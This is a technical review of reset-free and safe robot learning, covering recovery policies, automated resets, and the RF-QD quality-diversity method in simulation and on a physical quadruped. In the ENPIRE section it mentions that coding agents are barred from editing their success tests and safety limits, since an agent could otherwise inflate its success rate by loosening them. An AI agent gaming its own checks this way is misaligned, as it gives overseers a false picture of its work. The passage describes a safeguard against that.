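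Most runs on the flat floor needed no human help, though in some the robot got stuck in a corner. Training on a foam mattress of 1.85 by 1.3 m, or on doormats covering 2.4 by 2.4 m, required 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attribute these mainly to the smaller workspaces, but the stand-up routine also failed when a foot jammed in a crevice of the doormat. In simulations of all three workspace sizes, the robot left the area only 5 to 10 per cent as often with the scheduler as with a single task.

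In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured how much robot time and human help a similar loop needed on a small robot arm. One policy puts a cube in a tray, and another takes it out again. Placing succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts and retrieving in 30 of 32. In 51 minutes of robot time, a person stepped in 11 times, sometimes only to set up the cube at the start of a session. The loop failed when the cube landed where neither policy could reach it, much as Minitaur's failed in the corners.

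The arm also needed its own reset between attempts. The placing policy had learned from demonstrations that all began in the same pose, and it failed all five times it started from where the last attempt had ended. Returning the arm to the starting pose used in the demonstrations solved the problem, but this and the wait for the cube detector took about a quarter of the robot's time.

### Handing over before a fall

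Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, tried to prevent falls altogether. A learner policy practises the new skill. When the robot is close to falling, a recovery policy takes over and returns it to a steady stance. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, compares this to a child's training wheels.

On the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of 12.7 kg, the recovery policy takes over as soon as any of these thresholds is crossed:

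- the trunk's height leaves the range from 20 to 30 cm;
- its roll or pitch exceeds about 15 degrees;
- the robot moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s;
- the trunk rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second.

The designers started from a theory of where a robot has to step to catch itself, then adjusted the thresholds on the real robot while it followed a random policy. The robot could also fall during this adjustment, before learning began.

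The switch from the learner to the recovery policy depends only on the robot's current state. A dynamics model is then used to determine when the learner gets control back. It predicts the robot's states under the learner over the next few steps, and the recovery policy keeps control if any of them crosses a threshold. Without this check, control can switch back and forth rapidly. Yang and colleagues varied how far ahead the model predicts in a simulated task called catwalk, in which a larger robot walks with its left and right feet close together.

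| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 s look-ahead | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.32 s look-ahead | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

A look-ahead of 0.32 s prevented almost two thirds of the falls with little loss of reward, though the recovery policy acted nearly twice as often. Recovery RL, an earlier method, switches policies according to a safety critic, a learned estimate of the future penalty from unsafe states. Yang and colleagues attribute Recovery RL's poor result to training the critic on a policy that sought out falls, which made its estimates inaccurate for the learner's policy.

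The look-ahead took too much computation, so the real A1 ran without it. Instead, the recovery policy kept control for one second each time it was triggered. The hardware results below therefore test the thresholds and the recovery policy, but not the model's predictions.

| Task on the real robot | Training data | Falls | Share of steps under recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | 20% at first, almost 0% at the end | 34% less energy |
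| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at first | feet 41% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | up to four jumps on two legs |

The robot learned the first two tasks from scratch and started two-leg balance from a policy trained in simulation. The 74 minutes without a fall are a good result for a robot learning to walk, but if the risk was constant, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is still about one fall every 25 minutes. In two-leg balance, the robot fell about once every seven minutes.

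Recovery RL also avoided falls at the start of the catwalk task on the real robot, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6 per cent of the steps, compared with 6.8 per cent for the new method. This left the learner so little time in control that it would have needed far longer to improve.

Preventing falls does not keep a robot inside its workspace. According to Yang, the A1 walked back to its starting position by itself after each episode. It could do this because it already had a working controller for ordinary walking, which Minitaur lacked. The training times in the table leave out these walks, at least for the efficient gait.

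### Learning from interrupted trials

A takeover also complicates learning, because the outcome no longer depends on the learner alone. When the recovery policy was in control, Yang and colleagues still recorded the action the learner had proposed, and they subtracted 1 from the reward. The learner thus treats the recovery policy as part of its environment and learns to avoid triggering it.

*ReBound* (2026) addresses a similar question for fast driving, where a fixed reset policy takes over after each collision. The method counts the future reward from the state after recovery, but discounts it for the time recovery took. If that state is worth 50 points, future reward loses 1 per cent of its value per step, and recovery takes 100 steps, the method counts about 18 points of future reward after the collision. Treating the collision as the end of the trial would reduce this to zero. Ignoring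 the recovery time would raise it to about 50, which would give the car too little incentive to avoid crashing.

A QD search would also have to decide what to store when the recovery policy interrupts a trial. If a gait veers left only because the recovery policy took over halfway, the measured descriptor describes the combined behavior of both controllers. Running the gait later without the recovery policy would produce a different movement or a fall. The search could discard interrupted trials, but in two-leg balance this would probably have left very little data.

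### Resets by machine and by program

A robot arm fixed to a table cannot fall or wander off, so a reset mostly means putting objects back. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software, automate this step and then improve the robot's policies on real hardware. The fleet has eight stations, each with two arms and its own agent.

In the first stage, the agents write the safety limits, a success test and a reset routine for the task, and people assess the results and ask for corrections. In the second stage, the agents improve the policy without human help, and they can call this code but not change it. Otherwise, an agent could raise its success rate by loosening the test or the limits.

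The limits restrict the arm's configuration and movements to a region just large enough for the task. If the arm crosses a limit, the trial ends immediately as a failure and the reset routine starts. Yang and colleagues' method, by contrast, lets the learner regain control and continue the same trial.

One reset routine prepares the arms to practise inserting a graphics card into a motherboard. The routine finds the card's slot in the camera images, grips the card and pulls it out. It checks the motor torque to make sure the gripper is holding the card, then carries the card to a parking position along a path planned to avoid collisions. If a step fails, the routine can try again. The reset puts the robot at the start of the hardest part of the task, so it doesn't use trials on the easy parts.

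Some contacts during insertion will always go wrong, so the gripper's force is capped. If a part is misaligned, the gripper stalls instead of breaking something. Xiao and colleagues consider this cap essential because the stations run unattended.

The agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, with up to eight retries, on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. If the nine attempts were independent, a 40 per cent success rate on each would be enough. They are not independent, since the robot can react to its last failure, but a 99 per cent rate is still compatible with many failed contacts. The agents took more than an hour and a half to reach a near-perfect rate at inserting pins with one station, and about 40 minutes with eight. These measurements do not show how often an arm crossed a limit or a reset failed.

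Walking robots can have automated resets too. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid learns to walk on a treadmill while a robot arm holds it from above. The arm follows the humanoid's horizontal movements and keeps it upright. If the trunk tilts too far or the arm's sensor registers a large sideways or forward force, the system stops and the arm lifts the humanoid back to its starting position. The arm gradually lowers during training until it gives almost no support.

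### How much variety each approach allows

Automated resets give a QD search the fixed starting state that its descriptors require, so the robot does not need an opposite behaviour to undo each one. However, a treadmill belt runs along one line, so a humanoid that turned or walked sideways would soon move beyond the arm's reach. ENPIRE's reset routines are task-specific, and its agents look for one reliable policy per task. The same reset could in principle be used to search for many ways of handling the same object, but Xiao and colleagues did not try this.

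With a recovery policy, the robot can practise any skill that stays within the thresholds. On the A1, those thresholds exclude fast sideways steps and crawling with the trunk below 20 cm. In the simulated catwalk, halving the permitted sideways and rolling speeds reduced falls only from 335 to 275 and more than halved the reward.

The recovery policy also works better for some gaits than for others. In simulation, the robot fell in 2.5 per cent of catwalk trials but in 9.5 per cent of trials with a pacing gait, in which the legs on the same side move together. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the sudden change to the recovery policy's different gait, which made the robot wobble. A search for unusual gaits would often have this problem because its gaits would differ from the recovery gait in many ways, and one recovery policy may not be enough for a whole archive.

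Using skills to undo each other requires the least equipment and does not itself restrict posture. But the scheduler can use a skill only if it moves the robot in a predictable direction, and each skill needs an opposite. Some variety in gait still emerged as a by-product, although the reward depended only on direction and smoothness. Minitaur learned a pacing gait forwards and a bounding gait backwards because its legs are asymmetric, and on the mattress its forward policy alternated between several gaits.

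The number of skills is the main obstacle. Ha and colleagues trained every policy separately, because sharing data between tasks brought no clear benefit. Training four policies, for walking forwards and backwards and turning both ways, took 320,000 steps, or 80,000 each. At that rate, 200 skills would take 16 million steps, about 89 hours of continuous movement at 50 steps per second. A QD search, by contrast, can use each trial to fill whichever cell the robot reaches. An archive of displacements also soon contains moves in many directions that can bring the robot back.

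## Reset-free quality-diversity in simulation

Lim and colleagues used this property of archives in a QD algorithm called Reset-Free Quality-Diversity (RF-QD). Unlike Reset-free Trial and Error, RF-QD starts without an archive and fills one while a legged robot walks around a bounded area. Before each trial, it predicts where the candidate behaviours would take the robot and rules out those that look unsafe. If the robot still leaves the area, it uses a behaviour from the archive to walk back.

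The tests of RF-QD used a simulator in place of the physical robot. An executed behaviour therefore ran in the simulator, while a predicted behaviour ran only in a model that the algorithm learned from earlier executions.

### Searching in a learned model

RF-QD uses the prediction method from *Dynamics-Aware Quality-Diversity for Efficient Learning of Skill Repertoires* (DA-QD; Lim, Grillotti and colleagues, 2021). DA-QD trains neural networks to predict the robot's next state from its current state and joint commands. To predict a whole behaviour, it feeds each predicted state back into the networks until the behaviour ends. It then computes the behaviour's descriptor and fitness from the predicted path, without a trial. Small errors build up with each prediction, so long behaviours are harder to predict than short ones.

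Each network predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one, to allow for randomness such as a slipping foot. DA-QD also trains several networks side by side, because a single network gives no warning when it has too little data. The model disagreement for a state s and an action a is the average distance between the predictions of any two networks:

disagreement(s, a) = average of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ over all pairs i ≠ j

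Suppose three networks predict that the trunk will move forward by 10, 11 and 13 mm in the next time step. The predictions differ from each other by 1, 2 and 3 mm, so the disagreement is the average, 2 mm. Averaging the disagreement over all time steps gives one figure for the behaviour. This figure falls as the robot collects data on similar movements. But a low figure does not prove that a prediction is right, because networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake.

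DA-QD runs the QD search on these predictions. It copies the archive, then selects and mutates solutions, predicts their outcomes, and adds those that qualify to the copy only. The robot then executes the solutions added to the copy. DA-QD adds those that still qualify to the real archive, resets the copy to match it, and trains the networks on the new data.

On a simulated six-legged robot, DA-QD reached a median archive size of 738 after 50,000 executed behaviours. Ordinary QD had not reached that size after a million. M-QD, an earlier method from Leon Keller and colleagues, reached 705 after a million. M-QD learns to predict descriptor and fitness directly from a controller's parameters, so it gets only one training example from each trial, whereas DA-QD's dynamics model gets one from every time step.

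A second experiment shows how far off the predictions can be. It used the trained model to search, without any trials, for a different archive, containing many ways to walk forwards. The search proposed 2,705 behaviours, but only 838 entered the real archive once the robot executed them. That was still better than ordinary QD, which found 662 in 3,000 trials. A wrong prediction only wastes a trial when the search has no hazards, but in RF-QD it can put the robot outside its safe region.

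### One trial at a time

DA-QD executes its candidates in parallel, each from the same starting state. A single robot without resets has to take them one by one, and the order matters because every trial moves the robot. RF-QD therefore adds a buffer of waiting candidates and a rule for choosing among them:

1. Execute some random behaviours, store them, and train the networks on the data.
2. If the buffer is empty, run the QD search on predictions and fill the buffer with the new behaviours it finds.
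3. If the robot is outside the safe region, execute a recovery behaviour from the archive and go to step 6.
4. Otherwise, use a safety filter to pick out the candidates that look safe from the robot's current position.
5. Rank these, execute the top one, and add it to the archive if it qualifies.
6. Store the new data, retrain the networks, and return to step 2.

The ranking can favour novelty, measured as the average distance from a candidate's descriptor to its nearest neighbours in the archive. It can favour high disagreement, to collect data where the model is most uncertain, or low disagreement, to stick to behaviours that the model can predict. It can also favour candidates that should end far from danger. The designer can combine several of these criteria in a weighted sum.

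A candidate that fails the filter stays in the buffer and may pass later, when the robot is in another position. A filter that enforces a location limit therefore usually delays a behaviour rather than permanently preventing it.

The random behaviours in step 1 cannot be screened this way because no model exists yet. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot would need enough free space around it to avoid damage.

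### A safety measure and four filters

RF-QD needs a map of the dangerous positions, which Lim and colleagues assume the robot already has. Writing Ω for the dangerous region, they measure the safety of a state s by

ε(s) = (dist(s, Ω) − β) / (max dist(sᵢ, Ω) − β)

where dist(s, Ω) is the distance to the nearest dangerous position, the maximum covers all the states sᵢ that the robot has visited so far, and β is an optional buffer distance. At the safest place visited, ε is 1. It falls to 0 at the border, or at β before the border.

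As an example, take a disc with a radius of 2 m and no buffer, and a robot that has already visited the centre. At a distance of r metres from the centre, ε = 1 − r/2, so a robot 1 m from the centre has an ε of 0.5. (A buffer of 20 cm would lower this to 0.44, and ε would reach zero at 1.8 m.)

Lim and colleagues tried four filters. Each uses s′, the state in which the model expects the behaviour to end.

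- **Minimal:** ε(s′) > 0. The robot only has to end inside the disc.
- **Contextual:** ε(s′) > ε(s)(1 − ε(s)). From 1 m out, the predicted value has to exceed 0.25, which means ending less than 1.5 m from the centre.
- **Gradient-minimal:** cos φ ≥ 0, where φ is the angle between the predicted move and the direction in which ε rises fastest. In the disc that direction points to the centre, and the robot may deviate from it by up to 90 degrees.
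- **Gradient-contextual:** cos φ ≥ ε(s)(1 − ε(s)). From 1 m out, cos φ has to be at least 0.25, which allows 75.5 degrees of deviation.

The table shows how the two contextual filters change with position. For comparison, the last column uses 1 − ε instead of ε(1 − ε) as the threshold in the gradient-contextual filter.

| Distance from centre | ε | Contextual: farthest end point | Gradient-contextual, as printed | With threshold 1 − ε |
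|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.9 | 1.82 m | 84.8° | 84.3° |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | 1.50 m | 75.5° | 60.0° |
| 1.8 m | 0.1 | 1.82 m | 84.8° | 25.8° |
| 2.0 m | 0 | 2.00 m | 90.0° | 0° |

As Lim and colleagues intended, the contextual filter restricts the robot near the border and leaves it free elsewhere. Since ε(1 − ε) equals ε − ε², a move may use up at most a fraction ε of the remaining margin. The robot may use a tenth of its 20 cm margin (2 cm) at 1.8 m from the centre, and half of its 1 m margin (50 cm) at 1 m.

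The printed formula for the gradient-contextual filter does not match its description. Lim and colleagues write that the filter accepts only small deviations near the border and relaxes towards the centre. The formula is instead strictest halfway between the centre and the border, and at the border it allows deviations of up to the full 90 degrees, which would let the robot walk along the edge. A threshold of 1 − ε would match the description. The formula may be a misprint, so anyone who rebuilds the method should check it against the released code.

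If the experiments used the printed formula, the filter was hardly stricter than the gradient-minimal one. Its threshold never exceeds 0.25, so it removes at most 14.5 degrees on either side.

### How a direction filter holds the robot near the middle

Both gradient filters reject at least half of all directions wherever the robot is. They stop a robot 10 cm from the centre from taking a short step outwards, although it has 1.9 m of free floor in front of it. This is much more cautious than the border requires, and it strongly affects where the robot spends its time.

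Let the robot be r from the centre, and let it move a distance d at an angle φ to the inward direction. Its new distance r′ satisfies

r′² = r² + d² − 2rd cos φ

Under the gradient-minimal filter, cos φ is never negative, so r′² can exceed r² by at most d² per trial. With half-metre moves, a robot starting at the centre needs at least 16 consecutive moves, all exactly sideways, to reach the border at 2 m. If the directions are spread evenly over the permitted half-circle, cos φ averages 2/π, and r² stays constant on average at r = πd/4, which is 39 cm from the centre for half-metre moves.

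Under this filter, a robot that moves as predicted will therefore almost never get near the border of a 2 m disc. It would leave only after very long moves or a run of badly wrong predictions. The margin would be much smaller in the zone of 0.5 m radius that Smith and colleagues later used on a physical robot, where a robot the same 39 cm from the centre would be only 11 cm from the edge.

### Archived behaviours as resets

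When the robot leaves the safe region, the search for new behaviours stops. The recovery policy calculates where each behaviour in the archive would take the robot from its present position and executes the one that should raise ε the most. It repeats this until the robot is back in the safe region. It uses only behaviours the robot has already executed, not the untested candidates in the buffer.

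This needs no separate training, unlike the recovery policy on the Unitree A1, and no matched pairs of skills, unlike the scheduler on Minitaur, but it does need a varied archive. If the archived moves point in random directions, the chance that none lies within 45 degrees of the direction back to the centre is 5.6 per cent with 10 moves and 0.3 per cent with 20. A move at 45 degrees is enough, because half a metre at that angle takes a robot from 2.1 m to 1.78 m from the centre. Recovery is therefore least reliable in the first few trials, when the archive is small and the predictions are also least accurate.

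Picking the behaviour with the largest immediate gain in safety works well in a disc, where the way back is a straight line. In a cluttered room, the robot might have to pass close to one obstacle to get away from another, and a rule that evaluates only the next behaviour would not find that route.

### Ten thousand behaviours in a disc

The main experiment used a simulated six-legged robot with 18 joints in a safe disc 2 m in radius. The descriptor was the robot's final position relative to its start. Each run allowed 10,000 behaviours, which would take more than eight hours on a physical robot at three seconds each. RF-QD used the gradient-contextual filter and ranked candidates by novelty. Lim and colleagues compared it with ordinary QD and with DA-QD. Neither accounts for the border, so the experimenters put the robot back at the start whenever it was more than 50 cm outside the disc.

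| Method | Resets | Steps outside | Recovery steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QD | 54 | 908 | none available |
| DA-QD | 114 | 1,039.5 | none available |
| RF-QD | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

With RF-QD, the robot was outside in 0.01 per cent of steps, and with DA-QD in about 10 per cent. These figures are averages over 10 runs, and a step is one executed behaviour.

RF-QD averaged 1.0 steps outside the border per run, with a standard deviation of 2.8. With ten runs, that is possible only if nearly all of these steps happened in a single run, in which the robot took several attempts to get back. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the border matters only after something has gone wrong with the predictions.

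DA-QD searches better than ordinary QD but needed twice as many resets. Lim and colleagues do not explain this, but the most likely reason is that DA-QD finds longer moves, as the 2021 experiments also suggested. Its robot spent about 9 steps outside per reset, compared with 17 for ordinary QD, so it crossed the outer 50 cm faster.

The comparison does not separate the contributions of the model and the recovery policy. An ordinary QD search with a recovery policy might also have avoided most resets, and Smith and colleagues later included such a version in their physical test.

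RF-QD scored slightly higher than DA-QD on coverage and QD-score, and both methods scored higher than ordinary QD. Lim and colleagues conclude that the selection rule did not sacrifice performance for safety, and attribute the small lead over DA-QD to the novelty ranking.

They also compared the filters and rankings in the same disc. The minimal and contextual filters led to clearly more recovery steps than the gradient filters. The gradient-contextual filter combined with a ranking by novelty or high disagreement gave the best coverage. Among the versions without a direction rule, only those that included safety in the ranking came close to the gradient filters.

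### Rooms with columns

A direction filter needs a single safest direction, which a room full of obstacles does not have. Lim and colleagues switched to the minimal filter for a second set of tests, in closed 4 by 4 m rooms with 0 to 15 columns. They ranked candidates by predicted safety and low disagreement, weighted equally, and left out novelty.

They compared this version with two forms of DA-QD, one that was reset after every collision and one that continued from where it was. In an empty room, all three reached similar QD-scores. As the number of columns rose, the score of DA-QD without resets dropped quickly because collisions made many of its trials invalid. RF-QD scored about as well as DA-QD with resets, even in the most crowded rooms.

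This is good evidence that the selection rule can replace resets in a cluttered space. It is weaker evidence of safety because the comparison uses QD-score, which reflects collisions only indirectly. A robot that occasionally bumped into a column would lose a few trials but hardly any score.

### Generic and specialised candidates

Lim and colleagues tried three targets for candidates in the QD search on predictions: high disagreement, low disagreement, and movement in a randomly chosen direction, as a stand-in for novelty. They compared these with the generic mutation they used everywhere else, which takes two controllers from the archive, adds a little noise to the first, and shifts it along the line between the two.

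Generic mutation gave larger archives and fewer recovery steps than targeted search under every ranking Lim and colleagues tried, even when the target matched the ranking, for example when a search for high disagreement fed a ranking by high disagreement. The targeted searches did skew the buffer as intended, but Lim and colleagues suspect that they did worse because this made the buffer too uniform.

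The filter makes this plausible. At 1 m from the centre, the gradient-contextual filter as printed accepts 42 per cent of directions. The chance that none of ten candidates is acceptable is 0.4 per cent if they point in random directions, but 58 per cent if they all point the same way. The published pseudocode does not cover the case where the buffer still holds candidates but none passes. A varied buffer makes that case rare and gives the ranking more than one acceptable candidate to choose from.

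### What safety cost in coverage

The result in the disc supports the claim that safety did not reduce coverage. DA-QD did not cover more than RF-QD, even though it could go anywhere, the floor outside the disc was just as flat, and its resets did not count against its 10,000 trials. The comparison of filters also supports the claim, because the strictest filter gave some of the best coverage. Recovery steps may partly explain this, since a robot is not trying anything new while it walks back.

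But RF-QD differed from DA-QD in both the filter and the novelty ranking, so a fair test of the filter would need a version with the ranking and no filter. RF-QD lost its lead in the empty room, where it ranked by safety instead of novelty. The filter may therefore have lowered scores slightly, with the novelty ranking making up for it. Lim and colleagues say that a ranking aimed at performance might have raised the scores in the rooms slightly but made the search less safe.

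The conditions were also close to ideal. Safety depended only on location, and the robot had an exact map of where it was safe. The descriptor was displacement relative to the robot, so no cell was permanently unsafe, and the disc was large enough that most half-metre moves were safe. The experiment did not count falls, strained joints or self-collisions. A gait that breaks a posture limit would be no safer after waiting in the buffer.

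The filter also checks only where a behaviour should end. This is enough for a straight move, because a straight line between two points in a disc stays inside it, but the fitness rewards curved paths. To reach a spot directly to its left, the robot scores best by walking a semicircle that begins straight ahead. Suppose it stands 1.9 m from the centre, facing 5 degrees away from straight out, and the spot is 50 cm away. The move should end 1.92 m from the centre, at 85 degrees to the inward direction. The printed gradient-contextual filter allows this, since its limit there is 87 degrees, but on the way the robot reaches 2.14 m from the centre.

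Being 14 cm outside for a second does no harm on an open floor, but it would at the top of a staircase. Columns make the gap in the check more serious, because a behaviour can end safely on the far side of a column that stands in its path. Checking every predicted state along the way would close the gap with little extra computation, because the model already calculates those states.

RF-QD accounts for uncertainty only when it ranks candidate moves. Suppose four networks predict that a move will end 1.7, 1.8, 1.8 and 2.1 m from the centre. The average, 1.85 m, passes the minimal filter, although one of the four predictions exceeds the limit. Ranking by novelty or high disagreement then tends to favour the candidates whose outcomes are most uncertain. ActSafe, a later method from As, Sukhija and colleagues, is optimistic about unknown dynamics when it plans exploration but pessimistic when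 it checks the safety limits. In the example, a pessimistic filter would reject the move because of the 2.1 m prediction.

### Guided Safe Shooting

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues, 2022) also runs MAP-Elites in a learned dynamics model, but to plan a machine's next action. The algorithm learns a single task. At every time step it tries many short plans in the model, executes the first action of the best plan, and plans again from the resulting state. It builds a new archive of plans for each decision.

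Each plan covers 10 time steps and gets a predicted reward and a predicted cost, which adds up its unsafe steps. The cost covers the whole predicted path, so a plan that passes through a forbidden area and out again does not look safe. There are three planners:

- Safe Random Shooting draws 100 random sequences of actions. It picks the one with the lowest cost and uses the reward to break ties.
- Safe MAP-Elites searches over small neural networks that choose the actions. Each cell keeps the network with the lowest cost, again with reward as the tie-breaker. Only networks with zero predicted cost become parents. If there are too few, the planner makes up the number with random ones.
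- Pareto Safe MAP-Elites chooses as parents the networks that offer the best trade-offs between cost and reward. When nothing is entirely safe yet, it can therefore build on the least bad options instead of starting again at random.

The grid has 2,500 cells, but the MAP-Elites planners try only about 100 networks per decision, enough to fill about 4 per cent of it. Two networks will rarely compete for the same cell, so the archive mainly spreads the search.

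Paolo and colleagues tested the planners on two simulated machines. In the first task, a motor swings a pendulum upright without passing through angles between 20 and 30 degrees. In the second, a motor at the middle joint of a two-part pendulum, the Acrobot, lifts the tip as high as possible. The reward is the height of the tip, from 0 to 4, but anything above 3 counts as unsafe, so maximizing reward conflicts with safety. An episode lasts 200 steps in both tasks.

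| Planner | Pendulum: reward | Pendulum: unsafe steps | Acrobot: reward | Acrobot: unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Random Shooting | −2.09 | 0.35% | 1.35 | 1.1% |
| Safe MAP-Elites | −2.20 | 0.63% | 1.64 | 1.1% |
| Pareto Safe MAP-Elites | −2.27 | 0.58% | 1.65 | 1.4% |
| MAP-Elites, no safety rule | −2.53 | 3.0% | 2.12 | 25.6% |

On the Acrobot, the safety rule reduced unsafe steps from a quarter of all steps to about one in ninety, but it also lowered the reward by a little under a quarter. The variety of plans helped mainly with reward. Safe MAP-Elites lifted the tip higher than random shooting but was no safer, and on the pendulum random shooting did better on both reward and safety. The uncertainty in the Acrobot's violation rates is as large as the rates, so these rates do not show which of the three safe planners is safest.

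Even 1.1 per cent means two unsafe steps in every episode, and the rate was higher early on. In the first 15 per cent of training on the Acrobot, Safe MAP-Elites was unsafe in 2.5 per cent of steps and the Pareto version in 3.8 per cent. The model has little data at that stage, and it makes a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. Paolo and colleagues name this as the main weakness, because a wrong model can steer the machine into an unsafe state. Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters*, observe more generally that policies trained to respect constraints often break them while still exploring.

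Unlike RF-QD, the safe planners explored less. Paolo and colleagues' plots of the states the pendulum visited show that MAP-Elites without a safety rule covered more of them than the safe versions did. The forbidden angles block one of the two ways up, and the safe planners mostly swung the pendulum the other way. This earned them more reward, probably because they had only half as much space to search. That helps in a task with one goal, but in a QD search the archive would lack the swings on the blocked side.

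## Two hours of quality-diversity search on a real quadruped

A year after the simulated tests, Smith and colleagues ran RF-QD on a physical four-legged robot. Each run lasted up to two hours, in an exploration area one sixteenth the size of the simulated disc. They used no simulator at any stage, so every behaviour in the archive came from the physical robot's walking. Nobody carried the robot back between trials.

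### The robot and its controllers

A laboratory at Imperial College London designed and 3D-printed the robot, a low-cost quadruped called Qutee. It has 12 joints, three per leg. One cable supplies power and another carries data to a computer. An external motion-capture system measures the robot's position, orientation and speed.

A controller is a list of 24 numbers. Each joint swings back and forth, and three of the numbers set the size of its swing, its timing relative to the other joints, and its duty cycle. The knee and foot of each leg share settings, so the 12 joints need only eight sets of three numbers. A controller runs for five seconds without using any sensors, so the robot can't correct itself if it starts to tip over.

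The dynamics model consists of four neural networks, which train on the robot's own data after every ten trials. As in simulation, RF-QD uses the model to filter out candidates that look unsafe and then ranks the rest by novelty.

Manual resets would have used up much of the two hours. *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes evolving gaits and leg lengths on another physical quadruped, which an operator moved back to the start after every trial. The robot walked for at most 10 seconds per trial, but the reset, cooling pauses and other handling brought the total to about 30 seconds. At that pace, two hours would allow about 240 trials, whereas Qutee averaged 600 with the full method and 1,400 with a simpler version.

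### Two circles on a map

The robot has a map with two concentric circles. Inside the inner circle, which has a radius of 0.5 m, it tries new behaviours. In the recovery zone, between 0.5 and 0.75 m from the centre, it uses behaviours from the archive to walk back. If it goes beyond 0.75 m, the experiment stops.

After crossing back over the inner circle, the robot must move further in before it starts exploring again. Smith and colleagues set the buffer distance β in the safety measure ε to 0.3. If that is in metres, ε becomes positive only when the robot is 30 cm inside the circle's border, or 20 cm from the centre. Recovery would then begin 50 cm from the centre and end at 20 cm, though they do not state the second figure.

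This gap keeps the robot from leaving the inner circle again immediately. If its next move is 30 cm in a random direction, it has a 41 per cent chance of staying inside the circle when it starts 49 cm from the centre, but is certain to stay inside when it starts 20 cm from the centre.

The buffer could also reduce variety, depending on how the software applies it. Smith and colleagues describe a new behaviour as safe if it is expected to end in the exploration zone, which allows straight moves of up to 1 m, from edge to edge. But their formula subtracts β here too. Taken literally, it requires every new behaviour to end within 20 cm of the centre, which limits moves to 70 cm.

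The recovery zone is only 25 cm wide, so a robot near the inner circle that walks 30 cm straight outwards can cross it in one trial and end the experiment. To prevent this, the zone would have to be at least as wide as the longest distance the robot can move in a trial. A faster robot, or one that runs each controller for longer, would therefore need more floor space.

### Updating a behaviour after reuse

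In simulation, RF-QD could rely on a behaviour's recorded descriptor when it planned the way back. On a real floor, the descriptor is less reliable because a foot may slip or the first measurement may have been lucky. The recovery policy is especially vulnerable to these errors because it always picks the behaviour with the largest predicted gain in safety, which favours behaviours whose records overstate that gain.

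Smith and colleagues therefore added a rule for behaviours that the robot reuses during recovery. If the archive lists fitness f and descriptor b, and the new execution gives f′ and b′, the updated values are

f ← (1 − α)f + αf′

b ← (1 − α)b + αb′

with α = 0.8, so the latest execution gets 80 per cent of the weight. The updated behaviour then has to qualify for the archive again.

In this invented example, the robot is 60 cm from the centre and facing it. According to the archive, behaviour A moves it 50 cm forward with a heading error of 5 degrees, and behaviour B moves it 35 cm forward. The recovery policy picks A, which should end 10 cm from the centre. But the feet slip, and the robot moves only 10 cm forward, with a heading error of 10 degrees. Since the fitness is the negative of the heading error, the new values for A are

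fitness: 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−10) = −9

forward displacement: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 cm

The robot is now 50 cm from the centre, and its heading is 10 degrees off. A would still look best with the old record, as it should leave the robot 9 cm from the centre. With the new record, A should leave it 32 cm away and B only 17 cm away. The robot chooses B, and if B works as recorded, exploration resumes.

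A may also lose its place in the archive. Suppose the archive requires at least 5 cm between behaviours and already holds one that moves 20 cm forward with an error of 4 degrees. A is now only 2 cm from it and has worse fitness, so the archive drops A. This is correct if A really has stopped working, but if the slip was a one-off, the archive has lost a good half-metre move.

With α = 0.8, old errors fade quickly but new ones enter almost at full strength. If the first measurement was 10 cm too long, an average of 2 cm of that error remains after one reuse and 0.4 cm after two. The random variation hardly shrinks, however. If separate executions vary with a standard deviation of σ, the stored value after many updates still varies with

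σ√(α / (2 − α)) = 0.82σ

A plain average of five executions would have a standard deviation of only 0.45σ. A high α is therefore better suited to a robot whose behaviour is changing, for example because its joints are wearing out, than to one whose measurements are merely noisy. Smith and colleagues did not compare different values of α.

Flageat and colleagues' algorithm for noisy problems keeps every measurement of a solution and bases its estimate on all of them. Its re-tests use up trials, whereas Qutee's need no extra trials because the robot has to walk back anyway. But Qutee re-tests only the behaviours it uses for recovery, mostly long moves towards the centre, so a short sideways step may never be re-tested during the two hours. Qutee's archive also has no reserve candidates to replace a behaviour it drops.

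### Runs with and without recovery

Smith and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked the model, the recovery policy or both. The version without both is equivalent to MAP-Elites. They ran each version four times, for two hours or until the robot left the recovery zone.

| Version | Model | Recovery | Average trials per run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RF-QD | yes | yes | 600 | joint best |
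| RF-QD without model | no | yes | 1,400 | joint best |
| RF-QD without recovery | yes | no | about 100 | low |
| MAP-Elites | no | no | about 100 | low |

The case for recovery is strong. If the robot leaves after 100 trials on average, its risk of leaving is about 1 per cent per trial. If that risk were constant, a run of 600 trials would have about a 1 in 400 chance of staying inside. The version without the model had no filter to keep it away from the border, yet it averaged 1,400 of the 1,440 trials that fit into two hours. Its four runs together fell at most about 160 trials short of the maximum, so none of them can have ended much early.

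The filter was much less effective on its own. With the model but no recovery policy, the robot lasted only slightly longer than with MAP-Elites. In the simulated test by Lim and colleagues, by contrast, the robot hardly ever left the disc. The smaller area is probably part of the reason, because an error of 20 cm matters much more there than in a disc of 2 m radius. The model had also trained on at most ten batches of data after 100 trials, so most of these runs ended while its predictions were still poor.

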